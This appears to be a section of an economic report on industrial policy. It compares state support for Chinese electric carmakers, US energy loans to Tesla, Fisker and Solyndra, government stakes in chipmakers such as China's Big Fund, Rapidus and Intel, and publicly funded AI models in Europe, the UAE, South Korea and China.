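The Chinese government did not choose one national champion. Kennedy counted about 200 electric car makers, and says that private firms such as BYD, Geely and XPeng led recent progress, ahead of the joint ventures. In 2018 the government also let Tesla build a wholly owned factory in Shanghai, so local makers had to compete with the world leader. Xing, Liu and Zhang argue that China's success required both policy and intense competition. That is plausible, though a study of one successful country cannot really test it.

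BYD sold 4.12 million vehicles in the first eleven months of 2026, 1.68 million of them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *BYD November Sales Top 500,000 Vehicles to Hit Yearly High* (2026). In the third quarter it was the world's fourth-largest carmaker. China exported more than 8 million passenger cars from January to October, up from 4.8 million a year earlier, while domestic sales fell from 19.4 million to 14.5 million, according to Associated Press' *China’s passenger car exports surge in October as domestic demand remains weak* (2026). Some carmakers were also rushing to ship cars before new foreign restrictions took effect, according to Yicai Global's *BYD, SAIC, Other Chinese Carmakers Post Historic or Annual High Sales* (2026).

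Too many Chinese car factories are competing for customers. The industry's profit margin in September 2026 was 1.4 percent, the lowest for any month on record, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry* (2026). Ren (2026), in *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers’ profit margins, price war plans*, reports that a carmaker earned about 1,500 yuan on a car that sold for 100,000. Drivers benefit from the price war, but suppliers and dealers have lost money.

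Local governments bear much of the blame for excess capacity. In 2020 Hefei rescued the carmaker NIO with 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) for a 17 percent stake in its main business, and sold most of its holdings in 2022. Other cities wanted a carmaker of their own. According to *汽车大战* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 经济观察报, these investment drives created too much capacity, and local protection now makes it hard to close plants. Zhai (2026), in *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China’s Export Chaos*, traces the export rush to the same cause. This is the soft budget constraint at city level, since a mayor who lets the local carmaker fail loses jobs and tax revenue, while carmakers in other cities benefit from higher prices.

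China has therefore built a car industry that has reached the frontier, but it is too early to say which firms could survive without aid. BYD probably could. It made a profit of 32.6 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) in 2025, about 4 percent of revenue, although it had benefited from years of support.

### Tesla, Fisker and Solyndra

The United States also backed electric carmakers, through a Department of Energy loan programme that Congress created in 2007. Tesla borrowed $465 million to develop the Model S and equip a factory. Fisker, which made an expensive plug-in hybrid, got approval for $529 million. Solyndra, the solar company, had a $535 million loan guarantee under a separate programme in the same department.

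The department handled the two failures differently. Fisker had to meet milestones to receive each part of its loan. It missed them, and the department stopped paying in 2011 after lending about $192 million. Fisker went bankrupt in 2013, and taxpayers lost $139 million. When Solyndra ran short of cash, the department kept lending and agreed that new private investors would be repaid first. Solyndra failed within months, and most of the $528 million it had drawn was lost. Juhász and colleagues propose a test of whether officials can let losers go, and the department passed it with Fisker by stopping the loan.

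Tesla repaid its loan in 2013, nine years early. A lender earns only interest however well the borrower does, and the interest on Tesla's loan fell far short of the losses on Fisker and Solyndra. The Department of Energy had negotiated the right to buy about 3 million Tesla shares at a low price, which would have been worth around $250 million at the time, but it lost that right when Tesla repaid early. That sum would have covered the loss on Fisker, but not the loss on Solyndra as well. A government that expects one great success to pay for many failures therefore needs a share of the profits.

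The vehicle programme as a whole looks safer. It lent about $8 billion and lost about $180 million, because most of the money went to Ford and Nissan. Both would almost certainly have survived without the loans, so their repayments are weak evidence of the department's judgement. In 2015 congressional auditors expected all the department's loan programmes together to cost taxpayers $2.2 billion, a modest price if Tesla would have failed without its loan. Juhász and colleagues think it would have. But Daimler had already invested $50 million in Tesla, and the company raised $226 million on the stock market in 2010, so it might still have built the car without the loan, though more slowly.

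### How much competition and exports explain

The contrast between Hyundai and Proton is the best evidence for export discipline. Both had protected markets and Mitsubishi's technology, but only Hyundai had to sell abroad. But Hyundai's managers also controlled their company and bought know-how from many suppliers, while Proton depended on one partner and had to serve the government's social aims. An export target might have bankrupted Proton. Taiwan's attempt to set one failed in the 1980s, when it wanted Toyota to build a large car factory there and export half of the output. Toyota withdrew, and Taiwan never developed a major carmaker of its own.

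Export targets were evidently not essential. Japanese carmakers had strong rivals at home and went abroad largely for their own reasons. BYD sold only about a tenth of its cars outside China in 2024, when it was already one of the world's leading makers of electric cars. In a large market, competition at home can test firms nearly as well as exports did in South Korea, especially if the competitors include a company like Tesla. Exports are also a less reliable test when firms sell abroad because they have too many factories at home.

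Competition does not explain everything either. In 2014, 48 firms in China each made more than 10,000 vehicles, yet none became a leader in petrol cars. The state companies with the best access to foreign technology had the least need to use it, because they already shared in the profits of joint ventures with foreign carmakers. Private firms had to compete, but their rivals had spent decades improving their engines. Many of the same firms did far better once batteries replaced engines and established carmakers lost most of their head start.

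## State funds and shareholdings in chipmaking since 2014

Since 2014 several governments have tried to help their chipmakers by buying shares in them, which gives the state part of any profit and sometimes a say in how the company is run. Chipmakers have no shortcut like the batteries that let Chinese carmakers skip the petrol engine, because all makers of advanced chips need much the same machines and materials.

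### How a state investment fund works

A state investment fund buys shares in companies with money from ministries, state banks, state-owned companies and sometimes private investors. A management company chooses the investments within limits the government sets. The fund receives dividends, voting rights and often a board seat. It exits by selling its shares on the stock market, to another investor or back to the company.

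A state that buys shares in a company gains when the company's value rises, whereas the American government earned only interest on its loan to Tesla, despite the company's great success. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion each for 20 percent of five chipmakers. Four fail, and the fifth comes to be worth $30 billion. The fund's stake in the fifth is then worth $6 billion, which is $1 billion more than the fund paid for all five. A bank that had lent the five companies the same amounts would have lost almost $4 billion.

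But the fund has to sell to collect that profit, and selling shares in a national champion can look like a loss of confidence. A fund that never sells needs new public money for each new company and has more reason to rescue those it already owns shares in.

Shares can also hide a subsidy. If private investors would demand an annual return of 12 percent on a $10 billion investment and the state accepts 2 percent, the company gains $1 billion a year without receiving a grant.

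### China's Big Fund

China's main vehicle for state investment in chipmaking is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, the fund's purpose was to raise the country's self-sufficiency in chips to 40 percent in 2020 and 70 percent in 2025.

| Phase | Started | Capital | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Chip factories |
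| II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | Factories, with more for their suppliers |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Equipment, materials and other bottlenecks |

China's finance ministry supplied about 36 percent of the initial capital for the first phase of the national chip fund, the investment arm of the China Development Bank 22 percent, and the state tobacco monopoly 11 percent. Six large state banks supplied about a third of the capital for the third phase. A management company led by the China Development Bank chose the first investments, usually minority stakes in companies that already had other state shareholders. As a result, few people in the process were risking their own money.

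Beijing has since looked for money elsewhere. Li (2026) reports in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* that the state insurer China Life planned to supply 4.999 billion yuan of a new 5 billion yuan chip fund. A smaller fund has more varied investors. A subsidiary of the memory maker CXMT owns 30 percent of it, a Shanghai government fund 20 percent and an Alibaba subsidiary 10.2 percent, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*.

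The Big Fund planned to invest for about five years and then sell its stakes over about the next five. It began selling small holdings in listed companies in late 2019 but has remained invested in the largest ones. In 2026 SMIC, China's biggest foundry, used its own shares to buy out the minority owners of its Beijing subsidiary, including the fund. The deal made the fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The new shares are easier to sell, but they also tie the fund more closely to SMIC.

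### Failures and survivors

The best-known failure was HSMC, a chipmaker in which the Big Fund had no involvement. A district government in Wuhan and a private company with no record in chips founded it in 2017, and it planned to spend 128 billion yuan on factories for advanced chips. The private company owned 90 percent but reportedly never paid for its shares. HSMC hired a former head of research at TSMC and held a ceremony for the arrival of a machine from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates chip printing. It then pledged the machine to a bank for a loan. The money ran out in 2020, and HSMC closed without making a chip.

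Tsinghua Unigroup was a larger and more complicated failure. Tsinghua University owned 51 percent, and a company belonging to Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, owned the rest. Zhao borrowed heavily to buy chip companies and in 2015 tried to buy the American memory maker Micron. Unigroup defaulted on a bond in 2020 with debts of about 200 billion yuan, and new investors took it over in 2022. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption. The authorities also began investigating the Big Fund's general manager and the former head of its management company in July 2022.

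Yet in 2016 Unigroup had also helped found YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, with the Big Fund and the province of Hubei. YMTC survived Unigroup's bankruptcy. CXMT, which makes DRAM memory chips, started the same year with money from the city of Hefei and got much of its early know-how from the documents of Qimonda, a bankrupt German company. SMIC was fourteen years old when the Big Fund started, and its revenue roughly quadrupled over the next ten years, to $8 billion in 2024.

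China did fairly well on the test that Juhász and colleagues propose, which is whether a government can stop supporting failing companies. HSMC closed within about three years, and Unigroup's owners lost their company while its useful parts kept operating. However, the fund fell far short of its own 70 percent target. The research firm IC Insights estimated that production in China, including foreign-owned factories, met about 16 percent of the country's chip demand in 2020, and later estimates were still far below the target.

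### How far behind China was in late 2026

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. TSMC and Samsung both began mass production at 2 nanometres in 2025. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor manufactured by SMIC, was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out late that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a flagship Android phone from three years earlier (cited in Lee, 2026, *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). SMIC is further behind in manufacturing, with a process at best comparable to the 5-nanometre one that TSMC introduced in 2020.

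China is much stronger in older chips. OECD data in *The Chip Landscape* (2025) show that it has the largest total manufacturing capacity of any country, though Taiwan leads below 6 nanometres. Chinese foundries ran at full capacity in the first half of 2026, raised prices and made money, according to Hsiao's *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (2026). Most of their customers were Chinese.

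How far Chinese memory makers lag depends on the product. YMTC's flash chips are close to the best in the world, and according to an August 2026 DIGITIMES headline, CXMT's newest standard memory came within 1 percent of SK Hynix's on a benchmark. CXMT is much further behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of chips that supply data to AI processors. 박 (2026), in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*, reports a forecast that CXMT will struggle to mass-produce HBM3 within two or three years. SK Hynix started making HBM3 in 2022.

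China is furthest behind in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes them. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the pattern. They can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but every exposure adds a chance of error. If each exposure succeeds 99 percent of the time, a chip that needs ten comes out right 90 percent of the time, and one that needs forty does so only 67 percent of the time.

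In July 2026 a source told Reuters that China had started mass-producing its own immersion lithography machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that absorbed teams from several lithography firms. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 129 that ASML sold in 2024. The source said the Chinese machine still needs testing and is far from matching ASML's. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

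Only a month before this news, the AI Futures Project had expected China to make immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines that still need testing fall short of commercial scale, but they make that forecast look pessimistic. Immersion printing also requires a light-sensitive coating, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for it, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

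### Why China is still behind

China forced foreign carmakers to share technology, but not foreign chipmakers. According to *Re-Innovation Nation* (Minnich 2022), the number of Chinese policies that made foreign companies share technology in return for market access rose from 53 in 2002 to 339 in 2012. Between 1995 and 2015, China introduced 29 restrictions on foreign ownership in civilian aircraft manufacturing and 24 in cars, but none in semiconductors.

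Minnich attributes this to China's weak bargaining power. China consumed the cars and aircraft that foreign companies sold there, so it could threaten to keep them out. But most of the chips it imported went into products for export, so blocking them would have harmed its own factories. Officials, bankers and lawyers Minnich interviewed gave much the same account. The statistical evidence is also consistent with it, since China was more than twice as likely to use such policies in strategic industries that did little processing for export as in those that did a lot.

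Minnich (2026), in *Divide and Conquer*, argues that a government can get better terms when an industry has many firms of unequal strength, because the weaker ones will trade technology for customers. Taiwan and South Korea benefited from dealing with two such firms, RCA and Micron. Advanced lithography has no weaker firms to bargain with because ASML is the only supplier.

China's weak bargaining power with foreign chip companies explains its policy better than it explains the gap. China had plenty of leverage over aircraft and car companies, yet the C919 depends on Western engines, and ownership ties with foreign carmakers did little to improve Chinese cars. Foreign chip companies also shared some technology without a formal rule requiring it. In 2014, while Chinese regulators were investigating Qualcomm, the company agreed to help SMIC with 28-nanometre production.

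Export controls better explain China's lag in the most advanced chips. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never allowed its delivery. The United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019 and extended its controls to advanced chipmaking in general in 2022. The Netherlands later restricted some immersion machines. If these controls matter, China should be furthest behind in the chips that most need the restricted machines. It is further behind in the best logic chips, which need EUV, than in flash memory, which does not.

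But the export controls did not create the gap. SMIC began mass production at 14 nanometres in late 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a similar node. By late 2025 it was at least five years behind. The controls therefore seem to have stopped China from catching up and made its chips more expensive, but they did not push it much further back. They also gave Chinese toolmakers customers who had preferred foreign machines, much as a tariff would have. Even so, ASML got about 16 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2026.

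The Big Fund's choices made China more vulnerable to the controls. Its first phase put about two-thirds of its money into factories and only about 6 percent into equipment and materials. It also divided $22 billion among dozens of companies, while TSMC alone invested more than $50 billion between 2015 and 2019. Fraud and corruption were more dramatic but probably mattered less, since HSMC's spending was small compared with the fund's. Beijing seems to have accepted the criticism of its priorities. People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that the electronics plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritizes breakthroughs across the whole chip supply chain, which analysts described as a move away from piecemeal fixes.

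More money for toolmakers might have produced immersion machines a few years sooner, but it is unlikely to have produced a substitute for EUV, which ASML developed with suppliers in several countries. Goldberg and colleagues consider foreign technology as important to the industry's growth as state support. They attribute China's difficulty in reaching the frontier to its having less access to that technology than South Korea and Taiwan had.

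### Does China subsidise its chipmakers more than others do?

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that Chinese support is comparable to that of other countries after adjusting for the size of its market. The OECD (2026), using data on 525 large industrial firms, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that chipmakers worldwide received subsidies worth just over 2 percent of their revenue between 2005 and 2024, while those based in China received nearly 10 percent in 2021 and 2022.

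Much of the difference comes from whether a study divides subsidies by chipmakers' revenue or by the size of the home market. Suppose one country's chipmakers sell $50 billion of chips and receive $5 billion in subsidies, while its electronics factories buy $200 billion of chips. The subsidies equal 10 percent of revenue but 2.5 percent of the market. If another country's chipmakers sell $200 billion of chips and receive $4 billion, and its home market is $100 billion, the subsidies equal 2 percent of revenue and 4 percent of the market. China resembles the first country because it buys far more chips than its own firms make.

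The studies also count different things:

| | Goldberg and colleagues: policy count | Goldberg and colleagues: cost model | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2010–22 | 2004–19 | 2005–24 |
| Evidence | Announced government measures | Prices that foundries charged | Accounts of individual firms |
| What counts as support | Measures that favour the industry | Unexplained low production costs | Grants, tax relief and cheap loans |
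| Main omission | Most Chinese financial support, especially local | Memory chips, and the years since 2019 | State shareholdings |

The policy count is weak evidence on China because the database misses most of the money. The cost model avoids that problem, since a hidden subsidy should still show up in low prices. But it counts any unexplained cost advantage as a subsidy, and it may miss money that paid for a factory without making each wafer cheaper.

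The OECD's figures are closer to what most people mean by a subsidy, but they leave out share purchases, the Big Fund's main instrument. A 2019 OECD study of 21 chip companies did include shares on which the state accepted a low return, and with these counted, total support exceeded 30 percent of revenue at both SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup. Chinese companies have also begun to publish less detail about their grants. On the other hand, any young company building factories will have high support relative to its sales, and the OECD's estimates of support from cheap loans depend on what it assumes a commercial bank would have charged.

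China's government called the OECD report "one-sided and arbitrary" and objected to its definition of subsidies (Li, *China rejects OECD report on industrial subsidies as ‘one-sided’*). *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* (Zhu and Guo) examines more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies and argues that new industries increasingly rely on profits and share sales instead of cheap credit. This argument only partly answers the OECD report in the case of chips, because the state has bought many of the shares that chipmakers sold.

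On balance, Chinese chipmakers receive unusually large support for each dollar of sales. It is less certain whether China spends an unusual amount for a country that uses so many chips. Other governments have also become more generous, with support relative to revenue rising in most regions since 2020, according to the OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies*.

### Japan's bet on Rapidus

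After its successes in the 1980s, Japan fell far behind in the most advanced logic chips. In 2022, eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus to make 2-nanometre chips from 2027. They invested only ¥7.3 billion in total. Planned government support has reached about ¥2.9 trillion ($18 billion), according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

The state has bought ¥250 billion of shares so far. Most of them carry no votes, so it holds only about 11.5 percent of the voting rights. If the company's performance deteriorates, they convert into voting shares and give the state about 60 percent. The government also holds a golden share that lets it veto share transfers and technology partnerships. This arrangement leaves the managers free while the company does well and lets the state replace them if they fail.

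A government that takes control of a struggling company may still keep funding it, however. The US Department of Energy stopped paying Fisker when it missed its milestones, but a Japanese government that owned 60 percent of a struggling Rapidus would have more reason to keep paying. Its trade minister has already called the company "a national undertaking that must succeed", according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). That position is close to a soft budget constraint, in which a company expects the state to cover its losses.

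Rapidus gets its technology from IBM. It sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn the process and produced a working prototype transistor in July 2025. Taiwan had a similar deal with RCA, but RCA's process was old and thoroughly tested. IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015 and has never mass-produced chips with the process it licensed to Rapidus. Rapidus also plans to start almost at the frontier, about two years after TSMC and Samsung, whereas TSMC began well behind the leaders and could grow with its customers.

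Rapidus also needs customers. By mid-2026 it was talking to more than 60 companies and had quoted preliminary prices to about ten, but none had committed to a large order. Reaching stable production will cost an estimated ¥5 trillion. To recover that over five years, before any running costs, Rapidus would need about $21,000 per wafer at its planned output of 25,000 a month, or about $88,000 at the 6,000 a month it plans to start with. TSMC reportedly charges around $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer.

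Private companies bought ¥167.6 billion of Rapidus shares in February 2026, but Rapidus still wants about ¥1 trillion from private shareholders and more than ¥2 trillion in private loans. A large order from a company that could have gone to TSMC would be better evidence of success than private investment or loans. Japan has also subsidised a TSMC factory on Kyushu, which started mass production of older chips in December 2024. Japan got a working factory much sooner this way, but it did not get a Japanese company at the frontier.

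### The CHIPS Act and the stake in Intel

The United States still designed many of the best chips in 2022 but depended on Taiwan to make them. The CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion to support domestic factories, plus tax credits and research money. The largest grants went to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung.

TSMC's first Arizona factory began production in late 2024, using a process a few years behind its best in Taiwan. The CHIPS Act was only partly responsible, because TSMC had announced the factory in May 2020, before the Act passed. TSMC has since raised its planned American investment to $165 billion. It announced the last $100 billion in 2025, under threat of tariffs and without a new grant.

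Whether such factories are worth their extra cost depends mainly on the risk of losing supplies from Taiwan. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, models competition between foundries and finds that the best subsidy is low when that risk is low. Scissors (2025), in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, stresses the waste and corruption that industrial policy brings but still accepts safer supply chains as a possible gain.

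Intel had fallen behind TSMC in manufacturing and lost $18.8 billion in 2024. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of promised support into a 9.9 percent stake in the company, at $20.47 a share. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. The deal has become a precedent for proposed state stakes in AI developers.

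Taxpayers gained a share in any recovery at Intel but gave up some control. Under the original grant, the company had to reach milestones before it got the money. Under the new agreement, the government dropped most of those conditions and paid at once. By the end of 2025 the shares had risen to about $37, giving the government a paper profit of about $7 billion. The gain is weak evidence that the policy worked, since investors may have been betting on further government help.

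Intel has made technical progress. In 2025 it began mass production in Arizona of its 18A process, which roughly competes with TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and laptops with the new chips went on sale in January 2026. It had announced 18A in 2021, before the government offered any money. Its factories, however, lost $10.3 billion in 2025, after losing $13.4 billion in 2024, and sold almost everything to Intel's own product divisions. Government backing has grown, but Intel denies that Washington directs its recovery (Yu 2026, *US backing grows, but Intel insists turnaround remains independently run*).

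In July 2026 the Commerce Department shifted its support to the parts of a computer that move and store data for AI, offering $874 million to seven companies (Cytera 2026, *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*). GlobalFoundries could get up to $300 million for optical connections between chips, Kepler up to $245 million for new memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment to package several chips together. Cytera welcomes the change because small sums can attract private money at a bottleneck, while copying all of Taiwan's factories would be ruinously expensive. SEMATECH made a similar change when it began to support suppliers instead of chipmakers. However, the offers are only letters of intent, customers have yet to adopt the technologies, and the total is about 2 percent of what the Act provided for factories.

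### Europe's target

The EU Chips Act of 2023 aimed to double Europe's share of world chip production by value to 20 percent by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to meet that target. The European Commission forecast a share of 11.7 percent in 2030, up from 9.8 percent in 2022. The Commission controlled only about 5 percent of the €86 billion that it expected governments, companies and the EU to invest, so it could do little to steer the rest. The auditors compared the €86 billion with the €405 billion that the world's leading chipmakers had invested in three years.

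Europe's plan also depended heavily on a few companies. Germany had promised Intel €9.9 billion for two advanced factories in Magdeburg, and Intel cancelled them in July 2025 to save money. Germany had not yet paid the subsidy, so it lost several years but very little money. TSMC, however, is building a factory in Dresden with up to €5 billion in German aid. The factory will make older types of chips that Europe's carmakers need, and three European companies each own 10 percent of it.

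## What public money has achieved in frontier AI

Companies that build AI models account for much of the new demand for advanced chips, and they spend far more each year than any programme described so far. Governments have still funded their own models. None has led the world, though some have served other purposes well.

### Public and private scale

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Its developers most need compute, the processing power to train and run the models. They also need data, and engineers who can keep thousands of processors working on one calculation for months. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that South Korea's government will invest 4.7 trillion won in a frontier project starting in 2027, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors and 0.8 trillion for training data.

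A developer then needs revenue, because competitors overtake most models within months and the next one usually costs more. Customers also supply feedback. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use this feedback to improve their models and seldom share it. A model that few people use is therefore likely to fall further behind.

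Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, and Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, attributes it to building AI infrastructure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. This total is a poor measure of current spending because the payments run until 2045 and, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or can be terminated.

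Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Its revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A year of sales at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, so Anthropic needs fast growth or outside investors to cover these payments and its other costs.

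The European Union plans up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. DW puts the total cost at €30 billion ($34 billion), with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, the four American companies spend $34 billion in about 15 days. Most of the public money is uncertain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has firmly committed only around €1 billion, which member states should match, and that the rest depends on a budget they have yet to agree on.

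The tender requires four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in total. At €30 billion, that is about €50,000 per chip, including the buildings. South Korea has budgeted about $289,000 per processor. The two figures may cover different equipment, but it seems unlikely that Europe can fill all seven sites with the newest chips for €30 billion.

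### BLOOM, Falcon and Apertus

Developers usually estimate the work of training a model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The formula gives these results for three publicly backed models, in trillions of trillions of operations:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Standing at release |
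|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (France) | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 0.4 | As large as GPT-3, two years later, but weaker in English |
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 | Among the best open models, behind GPT-4 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 | Close to open models of 2024, far behind the leaders |

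Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 20 on the same scale. Apertus, released two and a half years later, is at about a third of that.

The French government supported BLOOM, a large language model built so that anyone could inspect it, with time on its Jean Zay supercomputer worth about €3 million. OpenAI had kept the parameters of GPT-3 private, so outside researchers could study only its answers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated the work on BLOOM. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 people from 250 organisations took part. BLOOM covered 46 languages, many of which commercial developers had neglected. Few people used it for long, but for a very low price it gave researchers a large model they could inspect.

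Abu Dhabi was more interested in leading. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute hoped that its Falcon language models would attract researchers and make the UAE less dependent on foreign technology. It rented 4,096 Nvidia processors from Amazon to train the largest version, and Falcon briefly topped a popular ranking of open models. The institute later turned to much smaller models, while MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment fund, bought shares in OpenAI. The shares give Abu Dhabi part of any profit without the cost of developing competitive models, but they don't give it technology of its own.

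Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre developed Apertus to show that an AI model could be completely open. They met this aim by publishing the training data and methods as well as the parameters, and they kept websites whose owners had objected out of the training data. They never expected Apertus to beat the best commercial models. The public Swiss AI Initiative behind it had a research budget of about 20 million francs, plus time on a supercomputer that Switzerland had already bought.

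Other European governments supported models for their own languages, including Swedish, Finnish and Italian. Tan and colleagues find that this divided public computing among so many projects that none had enough to train a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million processor-hours on four European supercomputers. One gigafactory with 100,000 chips could supply that many in about four days. Tan and colleagues call the consortium's models so far "unremarkable" beside the leading open ones, and their judgement carries some weight because several people who wrote the paper work on such projects.

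The same paper reports one clear success. LAION, a German nonprofit, used public supercomputers to build models that connect pictures or sounds with words. The models matched private companies' similar models when they came out, and people downloaded one of them 14 million times a month in early 2026. LAION's models were far cheaper to train than a general language model, so a research grant could pay for competitive work.

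### South Korea's contest

South Korea made a more direct attempt to catch up. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop a national foundation model, a general model that other companies can adapt. The ministry lent the teams Nvidia processors and planned to eliminate some teams at each stage. The original target was about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The ministry also wanted Korean industry and public services to use more AI and rely less on foreign suppliers.

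The wish for independence affected which teams stayed in the contest. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company, after a dispute over its use of a component from China's Alibaba. Brazil's restrictions on foreign computer technology had also made local firms reinvent existing products, but Korea's independence rule applied only to the teams that received support.

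Motif Technologies, a start-up outside the original five, took a vacant place. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that its model ranked tenth in the world on an independent index and first among models from outside the United States and China. In August the ministry eliminated Motif too. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, expert reviews for 35 and users' opinions for 25, and the judges thought Motif's model was less useful in practice. The survivors had an advantage in practical use, since SK Telecom already had large commercial services and Upstage worked with the web portal Daum.

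The ministry had good reason to consider users, since Japan's Fifth Generation project had built fast machines that hardly anyone wanted. But if the main aim was to approach the frontier, dropping the team with the best score on the index was odd. The ministry was using the contest to find both the best technology and the most useful supplier, but the company with the best technology turned out not to be the most useful supplier.

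By October the ministry had conceded that the 95 percent target was out of date. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) quotes a head of LG AI Research, one of the remaining teams, as saying that small models alone could not close the gap. The ministry still plans to give each of two finalists 1,000 processors for 2027. It will also start a separate frontier project with ten times as many, which the finalists can choose to join. It has not decided how to organise that project, though a single company is one option. The firms involved will have to match the state's investment, and the government will take shares so that the public gets part of any return. The vice minister in charge said that elimination had left a stigma on the losing companies.

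The new project aims to compete with the best open Chinese models, a lower target than matching the American leaders. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The contest probably improved Korean models, and the ministry says the gap narrowed from the first stage to the second. The state's share of the credit is harder to judge, because LG and SK Telecom were large companies that had been developing AI before the contest began.

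### What the Chinese state supplied

China is the only country besides the United States with several companies near the frontier. In late 2026 its best models trailed the leading American models by some months. Most of these Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

Public research institutes contributed mainly by training people. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with government support, announced a model called Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021 that had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it found few users. The researchers who worked on the Wu Dao models included Tang Jie, who helped found the developer Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot. Taiwan's ITRI had also mattered more for the engineers it trained than for its own chips.

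The state was less successful with computing centres. A 2022 national plan encouraged data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap, and many local governments built or subsidised their own. In 2025 Chinese media reported that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was idle. Some centres were too far from their customers or had chips unsuitable for training large models. Local officials had incentives to open data centres whether or not anyone needed them, much as they had with car factories.

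The Chinese government has also tried to create demand for AI. In 2025 it set a target for AI to reach 70 percent of selected uses by 2027. Its earlier police contracts for facial recognition may have been more valuable. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that companies whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to write more software for commercial customers as well. This is good evidence of a spillover, but police video is of little use for training a language model.

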